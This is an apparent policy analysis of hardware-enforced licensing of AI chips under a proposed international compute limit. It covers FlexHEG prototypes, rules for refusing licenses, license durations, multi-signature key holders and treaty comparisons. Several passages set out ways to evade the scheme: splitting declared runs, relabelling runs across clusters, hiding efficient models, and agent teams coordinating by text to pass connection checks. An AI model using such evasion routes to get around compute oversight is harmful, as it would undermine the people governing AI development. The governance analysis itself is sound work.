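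In Dalrymple's original vision, the devices would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting anything, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Aguirre's office would then have needed neither the telemetry nor the chip registry. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this design was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody could justify relying entirely on an enclosure that hadn't yet been widely used. Inspectors would therefore have to examine devices from time to time, and would need a list of their locations.

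*Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model for governing AI agents, combines licenses with a fixed limit, a design the office could borrow. An authority grants each license online, and the chip meters its own work offline. A separate layer on the chip sets a ceiling that no license can exceed, so even a license signed in error or with a stolen key would allow only a limited amount of work.

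### What engineers have built

The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand. Intel sells chips with certain functions locked, and customers buy licenses to unlock them. This shows that a manufacturer can control part of a chip after selling it, and that some customers will accept that control. It is weaker evidence that a lock would hold against a government, which could put far more money and expertise into removing it than a customer trying to avoid a fee.

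Most demonstrations aimed at AI governance have controlled or recorded software without locking the chip itself. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a startup that works with secure hardware, built a proof of concept for leasing an AI model to a customer the owner doesn't trust. The tool, AIGovTool, ran the model inside a sealed area of an Intel processor, which kept the model's weights secret and let the owner control how much the customer used it, according to Mithril Security. The customer's computer could still run any other software.

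The two organisations followed this with a system for recording how a model was trained. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) calls it a "Secure AI Bill of Materials". EQTY Lab has worked with Nvidia and Intel on software that produces similar certificates for AI and other computing jobs, according to the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. Such records could help the office decide whether to sign a license. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that this kind of software can verify how someone used a chip but can't prevent other uses.

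A FlexHEG prototype was under way by August 2024. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. By April 2025, an existing prototype was taking detailed power measurements, which is a step toward metering a chip's use but does not yet stop an unlicensed chip from running.

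*WADJET* (2026) covers approving and dispatching whole jobs on accelerators built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. The office would need the same control over the GPUs in large data centers. Those GPUs have very different designs, and their manufacturers keep most of the details private.

### How soon a licensing system could be ready

| What would be ready | Estimate | Source |
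|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept in firmware | 3 months | Petrie, 2024 |
| More robust firmware | 6 months | Petrie, 2024 |
| Firmware licensing on new and existing chips | Within a year, at best | Petrie, 2024 |
| More secure licensing in new chips | 2 to 4 years | Petrie, 2024 |
| FlexHEG built into chips and older chips no longer useful for frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
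| Hardware enforcement, widely deployed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years | Ansari, 2026 |

Petrie bases the one-year estimate mainly on Nvidia's public description of the H100, which mentions signed firmware and protection against installing older versions. Petrie also thinks the change is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its graphics cards in 2021, because firmware that counts cycles doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. Petrie calls the development times rough because the internal details of the chips aren't public.

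Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy is much less encouraging. It sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing are in the third level, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is rated speculative. Remote disablement gets a split rating because Ansari considers it politically speculative regardless of technical progress.

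These assessments are compatible because they concern different products. Petrie estimated how long a willing manufacturer would need to write firmware that makes unlicensed use difficult and expensive. Ansari rated enforcement that states could rely on against one another. The year of work that Petrie estimated also hasn't started, since no manufacturer has announced such firmware for its AI chips, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch.

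Chips already in use would also need the firmware installed. Petrie suggests that governments could require this by law, or that manufacturers could make it a condition of warranties and governments could make it a condition of approving future purchases. Each chip could then sign a statement that it had installed the new version and could no longer run the old one. The advantage of firmware is that it could reach many of the roughly 20 million frontier chips that companies already own, which a lock in new silicon could not.

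Researchers disagree about how strong the lock has to be. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to withstand every attack by a state, as long as an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. Petrie and Aarne accept this for agreements that only verify past work, since a state cheating in secret wants to avoid being caught. But they think a guarantee about future work also needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it, because a state that has openly abandoned the agreement no longer cares about leaving traces. Aguirre's licenses concern future work, so the office would need chips with this kind of enclosure.

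Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. In April 2026, Ansari described it as still at an early design stage. If leading chip firms began developing hardware enforcement in December 2026, widespread deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 on Ansari's estimate. Until then, the office would have to rely on firmware locks for most chips and on inspectors to check for tampering.

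## Deciding when to refuse a request

A chip halts when its license runs out, so leaving a request unanswered has the same effect as refusing it. The office therefore needs a rule for settling ordinary requests quickly, so that its staff have time for the doubtful ones.

### The arithmetic of a request

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, leaves the steps of this rule open. One way to fill them in would be:

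```
find the chips in the chip registry
    if a chip is missing or a signature is wrong:  ASK
find the declared run that lists these chips
    if there is none:                              ASK

total = computation inherited from earlier models
      + computation used so far, on all clusters
      + computation licensed but not yet used
      + computation requested

if total > agreed limit:                           REFUSE
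if total > declared size of the run:               ASK
otherwise:                                         SIGN
```

"Ask" means the office sends the company a question and may sign a short license while it waits for the answer. A one-day license for the example cluster of 100,000 H100s covers about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of a percent of the 2025 limit of 10^27, so it adds little risk unless the run is close to the limit.

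Suppose the company is training a model from scratch and has declared 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Every three and a half days it tops up its chips to a full week of permission. Three of its requests might look like this, in units of 10^26 FLOP:

| Request | Used | Licensed, not yet used | Requested | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 7.89 | Sign |
| Half a week later | 7.77 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 8.01 | Ask, since the company declared 8.00 |
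| Two months later, after the company amended its declaration to 10.00 | 9.83 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 10.07 | Refuse |

In the last case the office could still sign for the remaining 0.05, about a day and a half of work.

Unused licenses have to count toward the total. Otherwise a company could collect ten weeks of licenses before using the first one, and each request would pass on its own. How much to count for each one is less clear, because a license measured in clock cycles doesn't determine how many operations the chips will perform. The office could assume that the chips run at full speed and correct the figure when the readings arrive.

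### A limit on a model, a license for a chip

The limit applies to a model, but a license specifies only a chip and an allowance. Once the office has licensed 100,000 chips for a week, the company can use them for the declared run, a different run or serving customers.

The office can narrow this gap by linking each license to one entry in the run registry and to the set of chips listed there. It then counts all work done by those chips toward that entry. But this link exists only in the office's records, and the chips don't check it.

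A company could exploit this by declaring two runs of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, each on half of its cluster, and then training a single model on all the chips. Both declared runs would pass, but the model would be trained with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that could make this harder: chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, so the two halves couldn't exchange training updates. The company could still train the model on the first half, carry the weights across on a storage device and continue on the second, but that would take about 23 months instead of under 12. To catch this, the office would need evidence of where the second run's starting weights came from, either from company logs or from signed receipts of the kind proposed for FlexHEG devices.

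Another gap is how to approve work too small to register, since large clusters need permission for that too. The office would therefore need a general account for small experiments and customer service, with a limit based on the company's expected use so that the company couldn't put a forbidden run through it. The example cluster can perform 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, so the office could also ask about any large group of chips that worked together for longer than that.

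### How long a license should last

A run doesn't normally overshoot the limit, because licenses count toward it before the chips use them. Overshoot becomes a problem when the office changes its mind about work it has already licensed, for example because it learns that the company started from an undeclared model. With seven-day licenses, the example cluster could then still perform up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 percent of the limit.

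Newer clusters would overshoot by more. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with nearly 10^27 operations, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there are plans for 400,000. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run took 90 to 120 days. These figures imply that each chip did roughly two and a half to three times as much work per second as an H100 in the example.

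The table shows the overshoot as a share of 10^27 FLOP, assuming that Astra's run lasts 105 days and that owners top up each license halfway through its term. Every chip can then keep running through an outage of half the license length.

| License length | Outage every chip survives | Example cluster | Astra's cluster | 400,000 chips of Astra's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
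| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 2.4% | 7% | 27% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% | 29% | 114% |

A seven-day license looks acceptable for the example cluster but much too long for the planned one. *Keep the Future Human* suggests licensing in small increments, which requires nearly continuous relicensing and lets the governor turn a model off by withholding the next license. But short licenses also make clusters more dependent on the office. If licenses lasted an hour, anyone who could disable its servers for 30 minutes would start to halt the world's largest clusters.

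The office can issue licenses of different lengths. A run that has used a tenth of the limit can't cross it within a month on the example cluster, so a 30-day license would be fairly safe. The office could shorten licenses to a week and then to a day as the total approached the limit. The largest clusters would need short licenses from the start, since a month of undeclared work on 400,000 chips could produce a whole forbidden model.

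### Checking the speed limit

Aguirre's limit on running AI systems, 10^20 FLOP/s in the 2025 edition, needs a separate check because it applies to speed. A weekly allowance caps how much work a chip does in a week, but the owner could use it up in three days by running the chip faster. Adding up past work doesn't help either, because a system that ran slowly for a year is still not allowed to exceed the limit for a day.

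*Close the Gates* suggests starting with a limit on the number of GPUs that can communicate at high bandwidth. The office would add up the peak speeds of all the chips on one list of approved connections and refuse any addition that brought the total above 10^20. The example cluster is exactly at this limit, so the office would refuse a request to connect another 10,000 chips however little work the cluster had done. The company could avoid the refusal by dividing the cluster in two. The limit would allow only about 30,000 to 40,000 chips as fast as Astra's.

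Aguirre proposes a more precise limit: a minimum interval between successive computations when the work leading up to the next one exceeds a threshold. A chip can enforce a delay, but to apply this rule it would need information about how much work on other chips had gone into its input.

Teams of AI agents make this much harder. According to Infobae, Astra can split a difficult task among subagents that test alternatives in parallel, while a main agent coordinates them. Under Aguirre's definition, the system's speed includes the work of every subagent whose result affects the answer. But agents can coordinate by sending each other text, which needs very little bandwidth. A thousand copies in separate clusters could therefore work as one system while each cluster passed the connection check.

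Operations per second are also an unreliable guide to how fast a system runs inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests. The speed limit may therefore go out of date faster than the training limit.

### What to refuse

Refusing a single run does the least collateral damage, because the office stops signing licenses only for that run's entry in the registry and the company's other work continues. This works well against a company that has reached the limit, but a dishonest company could continue the run under another name, since the chips would accept a license issued for other work.

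Refusing a whole cluster prevents relabeling on those chips, but it also stops customer services and any other research there. The company could still copy the weights to another site.

Refusing permission for all of an owner's chips would close that route too, but it would be enormously disruptive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computation at the end of 2025. Owners also often don't use the chips themselves. In Epoch AI's data on the largest sites, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic uses it. If the office refused all of SpaceXAI's chips over something SpaceXAI had done elsewhere, it would stop Anthropic's work there. Five large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, held about 71 percent of the world's AI computation in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much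 of that serves other firms.

It therefore makes sense for the office to start by refusing the run. It would have good reason to refuse the cluster if readings showed that the forbidden run was continuing under another name. It should probably reserve the widest refusal for a company that repeatedly moves forbidden runs between sites, and apply it to the chips that company uses, including rented ones, rather than to all the chips it owns. The chip registry would then have to record tenants as well as owners.

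### Mistakes, outages and appeals

Some refusals will be wrong. If a counter overstated computation by 15 percent, as an estimate from published peak speed and tensor activity did in Nvidia's A100 test, a legal run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to be 1.035 × 10^27. Two chips with the same serial number, or an old model that the registry attributes to the wrong company, could also lead to a wrong refusal.

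Even a low error rate would regularly produce wrongful refusals. If each of the 1,300 to 30,000 data centers large enough to need permission made one request a week, the office would decide about 68,000 to 1.6 million requests a year. If it wrongly refused one in every 10,000 requests, it would make 7 to 156 wrongful refusals a year. Infobae bases its cost estimate for Astra on $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $6 million to $8.4 million per idle day.

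Computers could safely sign most licenses, but a person should confirm each refusal. *Close the Gates* includes no appeal in its four stages, so the office would have to design one. A first review could take a few hours and check only facts: whether the office's readings match the custodian's copy, whether the registry entries are right, and whether the counters accurately measure a test job of known size. A panel independent of the staff who made the decision could hear the remaining disputes within a few days. Companies would still want access to courts, but courts would be too slow for the first review.

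Whether the chips should run during an appeal depends on the dispute. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a pause wastes time and money but rarely destroys the work. Training beyond the limit is harder to undo, because someone may copy the model. If the dispute is about whether the next block would cross the limit, the run should wait. If the company is far below the limit and the dispute is over a missing document, the office can keep signing one-day licenses.

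The office's own failures need separate treatment, because a company should not have to prove its innocence when the office's systems fail. Backup offices could have the authority to sign licenses. Another option is a sealed reserve of licenses at each site, which the operator could open only during an outage that the custodian confirmed. For the example cluster, a three-day reserve would be 1 percent of the limit. The office would count the reserve as licensed work until the company returned it unused.

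Hospitals, emergency dispatchers and power companies may rely on AI services that run in the same buildings as a forbidden run. The office can be generous in licensing these services as long as their clusters are small. A thousand H100s with a 90-day license could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the limit, even if the operator secretly used them only for training. Governments, not the companies, should name the essential services, and there should be a cap on the number of chips that qualify. Otherwise, large AI companies would claim that their own clusters provide essential services.

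Refusing new licenses is too slow when a model is already doing serious harm, because the licenses stored on its chips can't be recalled and could take a week to expire. The office would have to order the operator to switch off the machines, with the host government ready to enforce the order. If that failed, the machines should still stop when their licenses expired. An emergency order is easy to abuse because it comes before anyone has tested the evidence, so it could lapse after, say, 72 hours unless the appeal panel confirmed it.

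### Central checks on carbon and narcotics

Two international systems already compare transactions with registered amounts. Both show how an international body can refuse a request under rules that states have accepted in advance, although neither switches off a machine.

The Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse-gas emissions to fixed amounts, divided into units that they could trade. Each country kept its units in a national electronic registry. In Decision 13/CMP.1, adopted in 2005, the Protocol's parties required the UN climate secretariat to run an independent log, later known as the International Transaction Log, between the registries. The seller's registry had to send the log a record of each transfer before completing it. The log automatically checked whether the units were still valid, whether they also existed in another registry, whether both countries were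 eligible to trade, and whether the seller would keep its required reserve.

If the log found a discrepancy, the registry that had started the transfer had to cancel it. If the registry went ahead anyway, the units didn't count toward a country's target until someone corrected the problem. The log had a kind of veto, but it depended on national registries to cancel the transfers.

The Protocol also kept the automatic check separate from the judgment about a country's conduct. In 2010 its enforcement branch suspended Bulgaria's right to trade because of problems in how the country estimated its emissions, then restored it the following year. The log only applied the branch's decisions. Aguirre's office could likewise have software compare totals and a separate panel decide whether a company had cheated. But a refused license would stop the data center, whereas a factory kept running when its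 government's carbon trade failed.

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, as amended in 1972, is closer to a system of declared runs. Every year governments estimate how much of each drug, such as morphine, they need for medicine and science, and send the estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 independent experts. The Board confirms the estimates or, with the government's consent, changes them. If the Board and a government disagree, the Board may publish its own figure. It also sets estimates for countries that send none.

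Under Article 31, governments may not knowingly allow exports that exceed the importing country's estimate plus any amount meant for re-export. If trade statistics show that a country has received too much of a drug, Article 21 lets the Board notify other states. They must then authorize no further exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year, unless the importing country files a supplementary estimate covering both the excess and what it still needs, or the exporting government decides that a shipment is essential for treating the sick.

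The supplementary estimate resembles an amended run declaration, and the medical exception is a useful model for essential AI services. But the narcotics system has no global maximum. A country can get a higher estimate by justifying a greater medical need, whereas Aguirre's limit would still apply to a company that could justify a larger model. Statistics on drug shipments are also reported after the drugs have shipped, but the office would have to refuse computation before it happened.

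### Whether 10^27 is still the right number

When Aguirre proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no known model had used that much. GPT-6 Astra has now come very close. Large AI companies don't publish the details of their training, so the figure for Astra rests on estimates by Epoch AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). It is nearly 50 times the estimate for GPT-4 and about twice the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4, the previous largest known run. Astra could already be over the limit under Aguirre's full counting rule if its training data included text from earlier models.

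A limit of 10^27 FLOP would therefore stop the next increase in scale. A run as long as Astra's on 400,000 chips of the same type would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Another year of growth at Epoch AI's long-run rate of about fivefold a year would bring runs to roughly that size.

But freezing scale doesn't freeze capability, because algorithms keep improving. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. That is about 2.8 times a year, slightly faster than the 2.5 that Aguirre takes from image recognition. Both estimates predate Astra's generation, so the current rate may differ. At the lower rate, the limit would have to fall as follows just to hold capability constant:

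| Years from now | Limit in FLOP | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 79,000 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5,100 |
| 5 | 10^25 | 800 |

In less than three years, the number of chips needed would drop below the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. After five years, the limit would reach the size at which companies must now register a run. Newer chips would shrink the necessary clusters further, and *Close the Gates* warns that the system could eventually cover individual GPUs.

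Computation after pretraining complicates the count. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if the trend had held, but OpenAI broke the trend. Developers now use some of the computation that would once have gone into a bigger pretraining run for reinforcement learning, which they can repeat on a finished model. A company with a model at 9 × 10^26 FLOP could add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training each month for five months, after which it would have to stop improving the model or start again from scratch.

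The limit also doesn't distinguish between training a model to be more capable and training it to be safe. PC Gamer reported that a large part of Astra's computation apparently went into safety and alignment. A company close to the limit would be tempted to cut safety and alignment work first.

Models can also use more computation while answering. The 2025 edition limits the total computation that goes into any output, so this computation counts, but it adds little to the total. A thousand copies working together for a month, each on 32 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, would add only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even if they achieved much more than a single quick answer could.

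The case for a lower limit is strong if the aim is to stop AI from surpassing human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre suggested that about 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman systems. On that view, a limit of 10^27 FLOP is too high. Aguirre also argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a computation limit probably won't prevent dangerously powerful general AI unless the limit is quite low.

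Lowering the limit could ban models that were legal when their developers trained them. The 2025 limit applies to a model's outputs, so cutting it to 4 × 10^26 would, read literally, ban anyone from running Astra. Either the office would have to refuse licenses to services that millions of people were using, or states would have to exempt existing models, which would give their owners a lasting advantage.

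*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests, and could adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than any earlier model had needed. For instance, if a new model matched Astra with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the panel would have a reason to move the threshold to that figure. The paper calls for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

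One difficulty is that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, so these tests can't distinguish a model that barely matches Astra from one that is far better. Companies would also have a reason to hide efficient models, since revealing one would lower the limit for everybody.

Some rules would base refusal on what a model can do instead of how much computation it took. They would stop a dangerous small model and could allow a harmless large one. *Keep the Future Human* proposes such rules alongside the computation limit. Developers would need licenses whose requirements rise with capability, from simple notification to quantitative guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre accepts that computation may one day become largely irrelevant, in which case regulators would have to rely entirely on capability rules.

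Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Tests of a finished model also come after the training that the office was supposed to prevent. The office could count FLOP during a run and stop the run before it reached the limit, but it couldn't determine a model's capabilities from chip telemetry. It would need access to the model and people able to test it, and appeals would depend on expert judgment instead of a FLOP count. A FLOP limit is the better trigger for refusal when the office has to answer within hours. Capability tests are more useful for setting that limit and deciding which models trained below it companies may release.

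Dean and Larsen propose a shift away from capabilities research, which would target algorithmic progress directly because it covers experiments to improve algorithms and data. A per-model limit does not restrict those experiments, even though they make the limit less effective over time. But an office that adopted their proposal would have to decide what each large job was for, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

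## Who runs the office and holds the signing keys

A chip accepts any license with a valid signature, so the people who hold the signing keys decide which runs continue, whatever the office's rules are. If one director held the only key, that director could halt the largest data centers in every member state, and a thief with a copy could approve a run of any size. Splitting the key among several holders reduces both dangers but doesn't eliminate them. How the key is split also largely determines which countries can stop which others.

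### Splitting the key

Under a multi-signature rule, a license is valid only if at least N of M key holders sign it. Aguirre points out that any M − N + 1 holders can then "pull the plug" by withholding their signatures, because only N − 1 holders are left to sign.

Under a 5-of-7 rule, M − N + 1 is 3, so three holders can stop a run that the other four want to approve. Under a 7-of-7 rule it is 1, so every holder has a veto. The table adds two more rules for comparison. Its last column assumes that each holder's signing server is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others.

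| Signatures needed | Holders who must collude to approve a forbidden run | Holders who can stop any run | Renewals that fail because servers are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 | Practically none |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 in 15 |

The numbers in the two middle columns always add up to M + 1, here eight. Each extra signature required therefore makes it harder to approve a forbidden run and easier to stop a legal one. Likewise, under a 5-of-7 rule, a thief needs five keys to forge a license, and permanently losing three keys would halt every chip once its licenses ran out.

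Engineers can build this in two ways. The chip's firmware can hold a list of seven public keys and count the valid signatures, or the holders can each keep a share of one private key and combine their shares to produce a single ordinary signature. Shares look like the better choice if the public key sits in the chip's fixed wiring, as in Petrie's 2025 design, because nobody can change that key in chips already sold. The holders can replace their shares from time to time without changing the public key, so a thief would have to steal five shares between two replacements. However, the signature doesn't show which holders took part, so the office would need a separate record of who approved what.

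### Seven keys and two rivals

Suppose the United States, China and five other states hold one key each. Under a 7-of-7 rule, which requires all seven signatures, the United States and China can each stop any run in the world, but so can each of the other five. Under a 5-of-7 rule, it takes three states to block a run, so the United States and China cannot do it even together.

Alliances then matter more than the formula. If two of the other five reliably side with Washington, the American side can refuse every Chinese request, while China would have to win over two of the remaining three to refuse every American one. If four side with Washington, the American side has five keys and can also approve its own runs above the limit. Every license names a particular chip, so the key holders can refuse one country's requests and sign everyone else's.

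An agreement could guarantee both the United States and China a veto by giving each of them three keys and giving a neutral holder one. If a license requires five of the seven keys, either rival plus the neutral holder has only four, so every license needs both rivals and the neutral key never affects the outcome. A better rule might require signatures from the United States, China and any three of the other five key holders. Approving a forbidden run would then take both rivals and three more governments. Either rival could stop a run by refusing to sign, as could any three of the other five.

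*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) predicts that major states will insist on a veto over the rules that AI chips enforce. Without one, a majority could, for example, pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. The same reasoning applies to licenses, and an arrangement that gives Washington and Beijing each a veto is probably the only one both would accept. It would also deter refusals, because China could respond to a refusal of its own requests by refusing American ones the same week.

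But states could use a veto for purposes other than enforcing the limit. Aarne and Petrie's list of ways to preserve a balance of power includes giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the other's AI computation, though they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. A state that was falling behind could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and the leader might well call that extortion.

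### The institution behind the keys

Someone also has to set the limit, hire the staff and decide doubtful cases. Aguirre's 2024 plan leaves most of this to a new UN agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more detailed. It would create an Executive Council of member states and a Coalition Technical Body to maintain the limits on AI research, development and deployment.

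Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote a set of recommendations for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), after taking part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The recommendations concern military AI and don't propose an office, but they are useful for comparison because they come from security experts in both countries.

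| | Aguirre's agency, 2024 | Draft treaty | Expert recommendations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, China and other states that can make advanced chips, then more | Treaty parties; it is open which of them join the council | US and China |
| Voting | Not specified; the agency discusses limits with member states | Council needs consensus to take initiatives | None |
| Staff | An office in a UN agency, not described further | Technical body with a Director-General, whom the council can recall | None |
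| Inspections | None described; relies on telemetry and the registry | Yes, including checks that chips stay switched off | None |
| Who may refuse computation | The agency, alone or with the custodian | Technical body applies the limits; any council member can veto its decisions | Nobody |

A veto has opposite effects in the two designs that create a body. Under a multi-signature license, a key holder can stop a computation by refusing to sign. Under the draft treaty, a council member can block the technical body's decisions, including an order to stop a computation. If China sat on the council, for example, it could veto an order for a Chinese laboratory to end a run. In Aguirre's formula, this is close to a rule of 1 of M. The veto protects council members well against abuse by the office, but it makes the limit very hard to enforce against any of them.

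The draft also has the council's members pay the regular budget. The same few states would therefore fund and direct the technical body and could dismiss its head, while it monitored AI projects on their territory. The advantage is speed, since the technical body can act first and defend its decision afterward. Aguirre's agency would need that speed even more, because it would have to answer requests within hours.

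Sisson and Jiang's recommendations are much narrower. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that keep AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. A shared veto over computation is a long way off if experts whose job is to find common ground are asking for a hotline.

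National key holders might be slow to respond. In the same report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She says that agreeing on a response within the Chinese system may take days or longer. If China's signature were essential and the largest clusters ran on one-day licenses, such a delay would halt them. Governments could avoid this by letting software sign routine requests under instructions agreed in advance, but disputed requests would still have to go to senior officials.

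China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department. In the United States, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and it isn't obvious which of them would hold the American signing key.

Finding staff would be hard everywhere. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap": much of the knowledge about frontier AI is in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while governments have the authority to act. An office that hired from AI companies would have people who can read a training log, but some would be judging former employers. Xiao suggests that the two governments begin with designated emergency contacts between agencies. Their official AI dialogue, which Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start, has no verification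 or enforcement mechanisms, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

### Agreements with and without a live office

An international limit can work without an office that answers requests. Aarne and Petrie describe three kinds of agreement that states could base on FlexHEG devices. In these devices, a second processor checks the AI chip's work and can block it.

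| Agreement | What the chips do | What the international body does | If the body stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Prove what they have done, but block nothing | Supports the checks that states make on one another | Chips keep running |
| Rules enforced by hardware | Block forbidden work themselves | Agrees on new rules and signs updates | Chips run until their rules expire, if the rules have an end date |
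| Added discretionary powers | Also need a license or permission for their location | Decides case by case | Chips stop as their licenses run out |

Only discretionary licensing needs an office that is always open. Verification needs inspectors and somewhere to send the evidence, while a rules agreement needs governments to meet and sign an update every few months. Aguirre's 2024 scheme combines verification with discretionary licensing.

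Verification alone relies on the threat of retaliation. If one state breaks the limit or refuses to prove that it hasn't, the others respond, most likely by dropping the limit themselves. Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be the most stable, provided it deals with the risks that led states to sign it. A state caught cheating gains little, because all the others can start racing at once.

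Rules built into hardware prevent a state from quickly abandoning the agreement, since it can't rewrite the rules on its own chips. But a state that had secretly found a way around the rules could block any change to them by withholding its signature, while other states' chips remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this danger alone could make the arrangement unacceptable to key states.

They support the comparison with a small model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1 to each. Winning an AI race has a value of U, and losing it has a value of 0, as does a catastrophe. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that doesn't, cheating doesn't pay as long as

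U × (1 − p) × w < 1

With U at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the agreement holds if w is below about 74 percent. Faster detection lowers w, so in this model verification helps the agreement hold. The result depends heavily on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. If a state valued losing the race at 0.5, it would be tempted to cheat once w passed 61 percent. The values of U and p are also guesses, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what states would do.

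Discretionary powers have a use that neither of the other agreements covers. A government could move chips to a secret site and report them lost. Refusing to license those chips would restore other states' confidence, because the chips couldn't run if they were hidden and wouldn't need licenses if they were really lost. This works only if the government that reported the loss can't sign licenses for the chips itself.

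A live office would still have to judge anything a chip can't observe. But mature FlexHEG devices could do most of the work of enforcing a simple limit on computation without outside approval. An office that refuses licenses is easier to justify as a stopgap for chips without such devices than as a permanent institution.

### The fear of a foreign off-switch

Whoever can withhold licenses can switch off another country's AI, along with any part of its economy or armed forces that depends on it. With seven-day licenses, this would take a week. The office could call it enforcement even if the real cause was a trade dispute or a war. Military planners would have to assume that their licensed clusters would fail when they were most needed.

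A dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, shows how sensitive governments are to this. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. The notice cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

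Five days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement saying that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. Reber argued that a built-in control gives hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the US government a way into encrypted phone calls. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepted optional software that customers control, such as monitoring and remote-wipe tools, but called a switch in the hardware a permanent flaw.

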